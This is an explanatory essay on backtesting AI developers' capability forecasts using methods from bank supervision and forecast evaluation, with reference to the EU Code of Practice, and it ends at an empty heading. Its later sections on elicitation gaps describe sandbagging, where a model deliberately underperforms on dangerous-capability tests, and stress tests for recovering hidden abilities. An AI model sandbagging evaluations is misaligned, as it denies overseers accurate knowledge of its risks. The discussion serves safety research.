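# Testing whether AI developers' capability forecasts err on the safe side

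## What developers forecast and why a low forecast is dangerous

AI developers predict how capable their models are or will become, and they use these predictions to decide which safeguards to build and by when. A forecast can be a test score, an upper bound on that score, a probability or a date. Comparing dated forecasts with the results of later evaluations can show whether the forecasts were high enough to be safe or tended to be too low. Most of the statistical methods for this comparison come from banking supervision, where regulators compare the losses banks predicted with the losses they suffered, and from the general study of forecast evaluation. Nobody seems to have published work applying these methods to AI developers' forecasts.

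Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will score 40% on an evaluation suite for cyberattacks, a fixed set of tasks that yields one score per model. The developer prepares safeguards that suit a 40% model, but after training the model scores 55%. If f is the forecast, r is the result and d = r − f is the difference, then d is +15 percentage points.

If the model had scored 25%, d would have been −15, and the developer would have protected the model more than it needed to, perhaps by delaying a release or making the model refuse harmless requests. The developer can undo most of that harm. At +15, the developer has a model too capable for its protections, and better protections take time to build. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, Anthropic expected one of its security standards to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. A company can't assemble a staff that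 large in the weeks between a surprising test result and a planned release. A forecast is conservative here if it predicts at least as much capability as testers later find. The conservative forecast is therefore the high one, even though people usually call a modest prediction about technology cautious.

The harm from a forecasting error depends on where the model stands relative to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has decided in advance to strengthen its safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Test scores are only evidence of that ability, so someone has to judge which score should cause alarm. If the developer in the invented case had set that score at 50%, a result of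 48% would have been an embarrassing miss with few consequences, while 55% means that the model passed the threshold with the wrong safeguards in place.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or more computing time. Anthropic committed in 2025 to testing models without their safety training, because a refusal can hide an ability, and to considering the resources a realistic attacker would have. Any ability the testers fail to bring out leaves an elicitation gap, which is the difference between the measured score and what the same model could do.

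Developers therefore leave a safety margin between the capability they measure and the threshold. Anthropic said its margin covers the months after testing, when someone might steal the model, or modify it through the company's fine-tuning products, and push it past a threshold. For autonomous AI research, it instead used an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. A model that could not yet do this could not have reached the threshold itself. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 2023, set a sixfold margin. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Any safety margin implies a forecast, even an unwritten one, because the margin is enough only if capability rises by less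 than that amount before the next test.

### Three kinds of forecast

In an elicitation forecast, a developer predicts how much higher an existing model will score once people find better prompts, build better tools around it or fine-tune it. Checking the forecast requires testing the same model again, ideally with the best methods then available. If nobody retests it, the developer may wrongly assume the forecast was right.

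In a next-model forecast, the developer extrapolates from earlier models to one that nobody has trained yet. One way is to plot scores against what Anthropic calls Effective Compute, a scale that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold increase on this scale means performance improved as much as it would have with four times the training computation. The forecast can fail because the trend changes or because the developer trains a different model from the one it had planned. Better elicitation will usually raise the new model's score too, so a large d alone is not enough to tell which part of the prediction was wrong.

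A timeline forecast gives the date when some model will pass a threshold or enter a higher risk tier. The dangerous error here is a date that is too late, which is equivalent to forecasting too low a capability. If a developer names January 2028 and a model reaches the tier in June 2027, then in June 2027 the developer's predicted capability was still below the tier and the actual capability had reached it, so d is positive. Timeline forecasts can be scored only once a model has passed the tier, so early in the record, the scored forecasts will include a disproportionate number of dates that were too late.

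### Where forecasts are required

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for written timeline forecasts. Independent experts drafted the Code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signing is voluntary and that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk" under the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter alone.

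Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to estimate, for each systemic risk for which they have defined risk tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must justify it, stating their assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 3.5 also requires them to use their best efforts to collect information for these estimates by monitoring models already on the market.

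Forecasts are easier to check later if they give a probability distribution instead of a range. A developer might forecast, for example, that a model will pass the tier between early 2027 and mid-2028, without attaching a probability. The forecast would be wrong if a model passed in late 2026, but if one passed in February 2027, it would be technically right, and an observer couldn't tell whether the developer had thought such an early date likely. A distribution would show the chance the developer gave to a crossing by February 2027. If crossings keep falling within the earliest tenth of such distributions, the forecast dates are too late.

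Under the Code, signatories also commit to reassessing their safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and to logging each update with a version number and a date. Within five business days of confirming an update, they give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The AI Office should therefore come to hold a series of forecasts that predate the results and could be tested against them. These provisions don't give outside researchers comparable access.

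Measure 4.1 comes closest to a reason for running the test. It concerns the safety margin that signatories build in when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and to allow for three sources of doubt:

- changes in the risk itself, such as capability gains after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, for which the drafters' examples are under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments";
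- safeguards that people circumvent or disable.

On a natural reading of the Measure, a developer whose past forecasts were too low should keep a wider margin than one whose forecasts were too high. But the Measure mentions historical accuracy only as an example in brackets, and it gives no method for measuring accuracy or for converting a bad record into a larger margin. It is also debatable whether a forecast counts as a "similar assessment". If results had beaten a company's forecasts by 8 points on average, a regulator might expect 8 more points of margin, but the company could answer that its methods had since improved.

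Measure 1.1 also allows signatories to take account of aggregate forecasts and surveys that they produce with other providers. Companies that rely on one shared forecast will tend to be wrong together. The signatories discussed aggregate forecasts at a meeting on 27 March 2026, and the AI Office does not appear to have published a decision on them since. CADE's report on the meeting of 17 July 2026, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, covers the monitoring of models in use and the clauses that let a developer advance because its competitors have, but does not mention joint forecasts. The AI Office's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's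 first requests for information*.

In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, forecasting was one of four parts of a comprehensive assessment, which was required after a fourfold rise in Effective Compute or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. Anthropic committed to informally forecasting how much further training and elicitation would raise test results before the next round of testing. In a footnote, it listed two things to estimate: how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how the model would perform on the same tasks when that round began. Anthropic called these open research questions and said it would aim to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them for judgments about risk, which implies that it could not yet do so in 2025.

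The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has no such clause. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each report's "Looking forward" section covers plans for monitoring and reducing risks. Each report also reviews earlier ones, but the review covers changes in safeguards, decisions to use models internally and missed goals. This version does not require Anthropic to compare the capabilities it expected a model to have with those the model had.

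Anthropic still relies on prediction in one place, its threshold for automated AI research. It will treat that threshold as crossed if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years' worth of progress in one. The normal rate is itself partly a forecast, because the company compares against both the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI and the rate it would expect without such help. Anthropic will therefore treat the threshold as crossed too late if it forecasts actual progress too low or estimates the normal rate too high, since a higher normal rate means more progress is needed to double it. A test of whether these forecasts err on the safe side first has to establish whether a high or a low estimate of each number is the cautious one.

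As a signatory of the EU Code, Anthropic must still give the AI Office its timeline estimates. Its policy change removes the short-term predictions about named tests, which would have been much easier to score.

### Forecasts as a regulatory trigger

In all of these arrangements, a forecast informs the developer's decision. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that the forecast itself should trigger regulation. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models and give them read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the developer's current and planned work continues. A high enough probability would lead to intervention,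 most naturally a pause in development and a human audit. Work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen.

The argument for this is that rules triggered only by a demonstrated capability may take effect too late, since a test can miss the capability that matters. Abaluck wants each forecast to be specified as exactly as a contract on a prediction market. In the worked example, OpenAI releases a hypothetical model, GPT-7, for general use before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecast is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial contributing factor.

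Nobody can test forecasts of that event by waiting for it to happen many times. Abaluck therefore wants the systems to forecast more common things too, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and to show that they can match human experts on these before anyone relies on them. This is a sensible precaution, though skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to catastrophes. In Abaluck's own analysis of public forecasting data, the best models now do about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction.

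A trigger would also damage the evidence needed to judge it. If a high forecast stops a release, there is no result to check it against. The forecasts that can be checked will mostly be those low enough to let work go ahead, and a record made up of these could make a sound forecasting system look biased. Developers would also gain from keeping the forecasts low. Abaluck foresees that some might hide information from the forecasting systems and proposes penalties up to criminal liability for serious concealment. Under such a regime, a statistical finding that forecasts err on the safe side would affect whether companies may build their next model, so people would dispute how the test was set up.

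### The statistics a test needs

A pair is a forecast and the result it is compared with. The invented developer's pair has a difference of +15 points, and part of that could be luck in which tasks the suite contained. The *standard error* is how far an estimate would typically be from the true value if the measurement were repeated many times with fresh samples. For a score of 55% on 100 independent tasks, it is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 points. The 15-point difference is about three standard errors, so luck with the tasks is a poor explanation for it.

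It takes many pairs of forecasts and results, not a single miss, to show that a developer habitually forecasts low. The standard error of the average difference across n independent pairs is the standard deviation of the differences (their typical spread) divided by √n, so halving it requires four times as many pairs.

A test begins from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data would be surprising if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is that results land above and below the forecasts equally often, like heads and tails. Suppose a developer has ten independent pairs of forecasts and results, and eight are exceedances, meaning the result is higher than the forecast. The *p-value* is the probability of data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 56 of them contain eight or more heads, so the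 p-value is 56/1,024, or about 0.055. People often misread this as a 5.5% chance that the null hypothesis is true.

The calculation is a *one-sided test* because it counts surprises in only one direction. A two-sided test would also count two or fewer exceedances and give 0.109. Abaluck reports a two-sided p-value of 0.013 for the improvement in AI forecasting since 2024, so a decline of the same size would have been equally surprising. The one-sided test is better for safety because only low forecasts leave a developer with too little protection.

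By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Eight exceedances in ten narrowly miss that threshold, and nine meet it. *Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false by a given amount. A developer whose results beat its forecasts 70% of the time in the long run has a serious bias, but it will produce nine or more exceedances in ten pairs only 15% of the time, so the test's power is just 15%. With 50 pairs, the test requires at least 32 exceedances and its power rises to 86%, but a company that releases a few major models a year will need a long time to collect 50 independent pairs. A failure to reject the null hypothesis with ten pairs is therefore very weak evidence that a developer's forecasts are safe.

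## What it means for a forecast to err on the safe side

Forecasters use the word "conservative" in two opposite ways. In banking, a conservative estimate of a risk is a high one. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank supervision, require banks to add a "margin of conservatism" to their estimates. *Proving prediction prudence* (Tasche, 2020) calls predictions of loss prudent or conservative when they exceed the actual losses on average. AI safety researchers often use the word the same way. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes some arguments for an AI system's safety as "conservatively" assuming that some users and models will pursue their best strategy for causing a catastrophe.

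People who extrapolate trends often use "conservative" to mean the reverse, a low forecast. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made a low and a high forecast for each of two tests of AI agents, and called the low one conservative. On a test of software repair, their forecasts for January 2026 were 54% and 87%. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, similarly define caution among climate scientists as erring towards less alarming predictions. In one of their cases, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected in 2001 that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. That makes d at least +1.3 mm a year, an error on the dangerous side. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists' norms of restraint lead them to demand more evidence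 for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. If AI forecasters share those norms, their forecasts will tend to be too low even when nobody has an interest in low forecasts.

### Five standards

Even when everyone agrees that conservative means high, they can disagree about what counts as high enough. There are at least five possible standards:

- Forecasts are conservative *on average* if the expected difference is zero or less, E[d] ≤ 0. Some results may beat their forecasts, provided that overestimates elsewhere make up for it.
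- They are conservative *as upper bounds* if results exceed them no more often than the forecaster stated. For a bound u with a stated rate α, such as 5%, this means P(r > u) ≤ α.
- They are conservative *in every case* if d ≤ 0 for every pair.
- They are conservative *at the threshold* if they miss no crossing. For a capability threshold c, no pair may have f < c and r ≥ c.
- They are conservative *as probabilities* if, among the events given a probability p, no more than a share p happen in the long run. The events have to be the dangerous ones, such as a model passing a threshold.

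Tasche tests banks' loss estimates against the average standard, and the upper-bound standard comes from how supervisors check banks' daily risk figures. The threshold standard suits AI developers because they tie their safeguards to set levels of capability.

A forecaster can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a developer's forecasts are 3 points too high nine times and 20 points too low once. The mean difference between result and forecast is (−27 + 20)/10 = −0.7 points, so the record looks conservative on average. But if the low forecast was 40%, the result 60% and the threshold 50%, the developer was unprepared the one time it mattered. If the forecasts were meant as 95% upper bounds, one exceedance in ten would be twice the stated rate. That would prove little, because even sound bounds are exceeded at least once in ten forecasts about 40% of the time.

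A second developer forecasts 2 points too low every time, for models that score around 20%. Its forecasts don't err on the safe side, either on average or in any single case, but they never place a model below the 50% threshold when it actually scores above it.

Upper bounds limit how often results exceed the forecast, but not by how much. If nineteen results fall 1 point below their 95% bounds and one lands 40 points above, the exceedance rate is exactly the stated 5%, but the results average 1.05 points above their bounds. Probability forecasts can meet their standard and also leave a developer unprepared. If a forecaster gives each of many possible crossings a 30% chance and 30% of them happen, the forecasts meet the probability standard, but a developer that prepares only for crossings it thinks more likely than not will be unprepared for every crossing that happens.

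Only the every-case standard guarantees any of the others. A record with no positive d also has a mean d of zero or less, no exceedances and no missed crossings. But the standard is too strict to be much use, because test scores vary by chance and even a good forecaster with a long enough record will eventually fail it.

The same problem arises in forecasting research generally. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines three ways forecasts can be calibrated, meaning statistically consistent with what happens. It gives examples of all eight combinations of meeting and failing the three definitions, so a forecast that meets one isn't guaranteed to meet either of the others.

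The upper-bound standard also has a weak and a strong version. Banks report a daily figure called value-at-risk, often set so that losses should exceed it on only 1% of days. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had losses that exceeded the figure at a rate statistically indistinguishable from 1%. But almost all the exceedances came during the crisis, when the banks most needed the figures to be right.

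Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, distinguish forecasts that are right on average from those that are right given what the forecaster knew at the time. The banks came close to meeting the first, weaker standard but failed the second. An AI developer could do the same if its bounds held during years of slow progress but failed whenever a new training method produced a jump in capabilities. The second standard is better for safety, but it takes more data to test because the tester has to check the exceedance rate separately under different conditions.

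### Whether some misses should count for more

An average can weight every pair of forecast and result equally or give more weight to those with graver consequences. The weighted average is Σwᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the result minus the forecast and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose a model scores 6 points below the forecast on a suite of office tasks and 4 points above it on a suite about biological weapons. With equal weights, the mean is −1 point, and the forecasts look conservative. If the weapons suite counts three times as much, the mean is +1.5 points.

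The case for unequal weights is that the exercise is meant to prevent harm, and some harms are far worse than others. A bank that slightly overestimates its losses on a hundred small loans and badly underestimates them on one huge loan can still lose a lot of money, so Tasche wants banks to weight by loan size as well. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators set a lower maximum probability for more severe harms. They cite the International Civil Aviation Organization's risk matrix, which combines five levels of severity with five levels of likelihood.

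However, a bank knows the size of each loan in money, and nobody has a comparable figure for how much worse a point on a weapons test is than a point on an office test. In the invented case, the answer changes sign once the weapons suite has more than 60% of the weight, so anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can also choose the verdict. Unequal weights also make the mean less certain. If one pair in ten has half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the weighted mean is about as uncertain as a plain mean of 3.6 pairs, assuming that all the differences are independent and equally variable.

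Much of this disagreement is about what the test is for. Someone checking whether a forecasting method is biased has good reason to weight the pairs equally, because each is a trial of the same method, but someone who wants to know whether the forecasts protected the public needs to consider which ones were wrong. Tasche calculates both averages, counting forecasts as proven prudent only if they pass with equal weights and with unequal ones, and treating a failure on either as enough to raise an alarm. This seems right for AI too, provided that the weights are recorded before the results are known. Tasche's weights meet that condition because they use each loan's size at the time of the estimate.

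### The choice of scale

Another weakness of the average standard is that whether forecasts pass can depend on the units. Suppose a developer forecasts scores of 50% and 90% on two suites, and the results are 40% and 97%. The results differ from the forecasts by −10 and +7 points, so the mean difference is −1.5 points and the forecasts look conservative.

Now take the same scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

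| Forecast | Result | d in points | Forecast in log-odds | Result in log-odds | d in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | −10 | 0.00 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| 90% | 97% | +7 | 2.20 | 3.48 | +1.28 |
| Mean | | −1.5 | | | +0.44 |

The forecasts were too low on the log-odds scale because a rise from 90% to 97%, which cuts the failure rate from 10% to 3%, is a much bigger change in log-odds than a 10-point rise near 50%.

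There is a good argument for measuring forecast errors in log-odds. Test scores can't rise above 100%, so as models improve, their scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. Pimpale and colleagues fit such a curve to relate a general measure of a model's ability to its score on a particular test. Converting the scores to log-odds makes the curve a straight line, so if the curve is right, equal steps in log-odds correspond to equal steps in underlying ability. A forecast that misses by 7 points near the ceiling may therefore reflect a large error about the model's ability.

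But log-odds also magnify noise near a perfect score. On a suite of 100 tasks, going from 97 to 99 correct adds 1.12 to the log-odds, about fourteen times as much as going from 50 to 52. Two lucky answers, or two tasks with faulty answer keys, could decide whether the forecast is judged to err on the safe side. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to adjust it before averaging.

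The same choice arises with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at some success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose the forecasts are 2 hours and 20 hours and the results are 6 hours and 14 hours. The results average 1 hour below the forecasts, which looks conservative. But the first result is 3 times its forecast and the second is 0.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, the results average 0.54 doublings above the forecasts, which makes them about 45% longer.

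If horizons double at a steady pace, the logarithmic scale is the natural one because each doubling takes the same amount of time. With a doubling time of six months, an error of 0.54 doublings means the capability arrived about three months earlier than forecast. Hours might still be the better unit if the harm a model could do grew in proportion to the length of its tasks, but that assumption seems harder to defend.

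The upper-bound, every-case and threshold standards avoid the problem because they depend only on whether the result is above or below some number, which converting scores to log-odds or hours to doublings doesn't change. That is a good reason to report at least one of them beside any average. A tester who uses an average should choose the scale before seeing the results. If the average's sign changes on another reasonable scale, the average alone can't show whether the forecasts err on the safe side.

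### Why predicting 100% is no answer

A developer meets all five standards if it always predicts a score of 100% and gives every dangerous event a probability of 100%. But its forecasts are useless, because they would be the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

Some banks' risk forecasts have erred on the safe side. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined the daily risk figures of Canada's six largest commercial banks. Losses should have exceeded these figures on 1% of days, or about 74 of the 7,354 trading days studied, but did so on only two. They estimated that the banks had overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%, partly out of extreme caution and partly because the banks underestimated how far gains in one line of business offset losses in another.

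This happened even though padding can be expensive. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) describes rules that set a bank's capital requirement for market risk as a multiple of its own reported value-at-risk, so a higher figure obliged the bank to hold more capital. An AI developer would face a similar burden if a high forecast obliged it to build stronger safeguards or delay a release. If the forecast carries no such obligations, the developer can pad it and pass the test without making any preparations.

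Forecasts that erred on the safe side in the past may also not do so in the future. Before the financial crisis, the average risk figures of the American banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied were roughly twice as high as they needed to be. After June 2007, losses exceeded the figures significantly more often than 1% of the time at every bank, because the figures had responded too slowly to a change in the markets. Similarly, a developer whose forecasts have been too high for years could start forecasting too low if progress sped up.

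Statisticians have three main remedies for padding, and none of them is complete.

One option is to reward sharpness, which Gneiting and colleagues define as how concentrated a forecast distribution is. A forecast that puts 90% of the probability between 45% and 60% is sharper than one that spreads it between 10% and 95%. They recommend choosing the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. To show why calibration alone is not enough, they simulated four forecasters over 10,000 trials. One knew everything that could be known in advance, and another issued the same broad distribution every time. All four passed a common check of whether results fall evenly across the forecast distributions.

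Sharpness does not apply directly to a one-sided test. A forecaster who puts all the probability on 100% has the sharpest distribution possible, and only the calibration requirement rules that forecast out. If the tester relaxes that requirement to allow overestimates, this forecaster scores best on sharpness while overestimating the most. For upper bounds, the sensible equivalent is tightness, which means preferring the lowest bounds among those that results exceed no more often than stated. Tightness counts against a developer who always forecasts 100%, but it doesn't determine how much padding is too much.

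An asymmetric loss function penalizes forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high at different rates. Suppose the loss is 9 units for each point by which the forecast f is below the result r, and 1 unit for each point by which it is above. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the expected loss as long as 9 × P(r > f) is greater than 1 × P(r < f), so the best forecast is the one with a 90% chance of being high enough. In general, if the loss per point is a when the forecast is too low and b when it is too high, the best forecast has probability a/(a + b) of being above the result.

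Suppose a forecast is penalized 9 units for each percentage point it is too low and 1 unit for each point it is too high. If a forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%, the best forecast is 58%, with an expected penalty of 9 units. Forecasting the midpoint, 50%, has an expected penalty of 25, and forecasting 100% has an expected penalty of 50. Asymmetric loss therefore justifies a high forecast, but not one above 60%, however large the penalty for forecasting too low, because the forecaster thinks higher results are impossible. It also gives a reason for choosing a particular exceedance rate in the upper-bound standard, since penalties of 9 and 1 imply a rate of 10%. However, someone has to set the penalties, and developers and regulators would probably disagree about them.

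The remaining remedy is to use *proper scoring rules*, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of 20%, a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16 and a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.80, so padding worsens the score. But forecasts of 10% and 30% both have an expected score of 0.17. Because errors in the safe and dangerous directions affect the Brier score equally, it can reveal padding but can't show that forecasts err on the safe side.

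Some scores for upper bounds have the same property, including the 9-to-1 penalty. Nolde and Ziegel propose using such scores to compare a bank's own model with a standard one, in addition to the usual count of exceedances. For AI, the standard model could be a simple trend line through earlier test scores. A developer's bounds would have to hold as often as stated and score at least as well as the trend line's. These requirements would usually rule out a constant forecast of 100%.

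Some scores can favor an inflated forecast over a better-informed one. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price by a statistician who knew how the price was generated and an "optimist" who always predicted 5, about five times the long-run average. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 22.73. But when the score was the size of the error divided by the forecast, the optimist had the lower score, 0.87 against 0.97, because dividing by a large forecast makes the ratio small. A regulator who expressed each miss as a percentage of the forecast would reward inflated forecasts in the same way.

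Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know in advance either how they will be scored or which feature of their distribution to report, such as the mean or the 90th percentile. Otherwise, one may report a best guess and another a near-worst case, and the same d would mean different things for each. Under the EU's Code of Practice, two companies could both answer "2027 to 2028" when one means its central estimate and the other means the earliest and latest dates it considers possible.

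## Why the later result may understate the capability

An evaluation measures what a model did under one set of conditions. If the model solved 55% of the tasks, it could solve at least that many, leaving aside lucky guesses and memorized answers, but it might have solved 70% with better tools or more time. The result r is therefore a lower bound on the capability, but calculating the difference d = r − f assumes that r equals the capability.

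Let k be the score the same model would reach with the best elicitation that matters for safety, such as the best that a well-funded attacker could manage within a year. The elicitation gap is g = k − r, so the capability exceeds the forecast by

k − f = (r − f) + (k − r) = d + g

The forecast was high enough only if d is −g or lower. If the forecast was 60% and the result was 55%, d is −5 points and the forecast looks conservative. But if better tools would have raised the score to 67%, g is 12 points and the true difference is +7 points, which means the forecast was too low.

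Collecting more pairs doesn't solve this. The standard error of the average d shrinks as the record grows, but the average gap stays the same, so a hundred pairs tested with the same weak methods would give a very precise but biased estimate. Weak enough elicitation makes any forecast above zero look conservative, because if testers get nothing out of the model, r is 0 and d is −f. A developer that runs its own tests can therefore improve its forecasting record by testing badly. It may do so unintentionally, because thorough elicitation takes time and money that a company preparing a release may not want to spend.

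### Where the gap comes from

The best recent evidence comes from tests that gave models more computing time. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually stop a model after a set number of them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, including ones for cybersecurity and mathematics. AISI reports that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the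 budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

Newer models gained more from the large budgets than older ones did. If testers keep the same budget year after year, g will tend to grow and the measured d will drift downwards. The developer's forecasts will then seem to become more conservative, even if it forecasts as before.

More computing time doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work. The Decoder reports that every model in AISI's study stopped improving within the standard budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. It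 also reports AISI's view that extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work. In AISI's cyber tests, the testers told the model whether it had succeeded. Hackers usually get this feedback too, because an exploit either works or fails. Feedback on a biological experiment is much slower, so testing a model with immediate feedback could overstate what it would add there.

Missing tools can matter even more than computing time. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in a 2024 benchmark. With a new scaffold, the software that lets a model run programs and act on their output, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several, according to Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Pimpale and colleagues, who reported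 in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a test of software repair with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than testers measured before release. These gaps are probably larger than usual, because researchers are more likely to publish a dramatic improvement than a failed attempt at one.

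Testing a model without its safety training mostly avoids refusals, but sandbagging is harder to deal with. A model that recognizes a test might do badly on purpose to look less dangerous than it is. It would have the most reason to do this on suites that test dangerous capabilities, so g could be close to zero for office work and large for weapons. Evaluators then couldn't use the gap on harmless tasks to estimate the gap on dangerous ones.

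### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

A test suite can also understate a model's ability if its tasks are too easy. METR, a research group, estimates a model's time horizon by giving it some tasks it can do and some it can't. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the top of the range it could measure, according to a text reposted by 53AI.

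The analyst should record such a result as "at least 16 hours" and leave the pair out of any average that needs an exact number. If the forecast had been 20 hours, recording the result as exactly 16 would make d −4 hours, and the forecast would look conservative. But the evidence shows only that d is at least −4 hours, and a true result of 40 hours would make it +20. If the forecast had been 10 hours, the same result would be enough to show that it was too low.

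Testers may also limit elicitation to keep models from reaching a test's maximum score. According to Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026), the best models succeed nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, and AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task partly to keep the suite from becoming obsolete. The cap keeps differences between models visible for longer, but it makes the scores a weaker guide to what an attacker with more money could do.

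### Whether elicitation can give an upper bound

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, sets out when testers can trust a low score. For misuse, the testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors might reasonably stand in for lone terrorists if the contractors keep up with published methods for getting more out of models. The model might also do better in real use than in the test, so Clymer wants the developer to list the ways it might underperform in testing and show that elicitation removes them.

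Fine-tuning can recover an ability that a model hides in a test if three conditions hold. The model must also underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalize that underperformance, and the penalty must change the model's behavior. Each condition can fail. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training, a model might hold back on only one of the other five. Human graders might not recognize a superhuman answer, and human demonstrations might teach a worse method than the model's own. Clymer recommends stress tests, in which developers train a model to hide an ability they know it has and then check whether elicitation recovers it.

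The best objection to this approach is that a stress test can only recover an ability that someone already knows about. Clymer accepts this limit, and also that a model built to underperform might differ from one that learned to do so by itself. Clymer also relied partly on the models of the time being barely able to reason about deceiving testers, which is less reassuring now. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that he expects models to become still more aware of being tested. The approach is less convincing for abilities that exceed human skill than for those that people can demonstrate and grade.

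Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be, and a new scaffold or more fine-tuning might let a model succeed where it used to fail. The model might also learn a missing skill while working on the task. They think more thorough testing of the current kind can't remove this problem.

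But they also concede that, for misuse, testers need to consider only what human attackers could get out of a model, which may be much less than its full potential. Some evidence also suggests that the gap is finite. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Thiergart wrote their paper, finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period examined. However, GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% came from a new scaffold, which no curve of scores against tokens would have predicted. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that scores can level off because of a limit on time or steps.

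An upper bound is therefore believable only for a stated attacker, budget and period, which is why the definition of k above includes them. When a model acts against its developer's wishes, no human attacker's skill limits what it can do, so Barnett and Thiergart's argument is much harder to answer.

### What makes a fair pair

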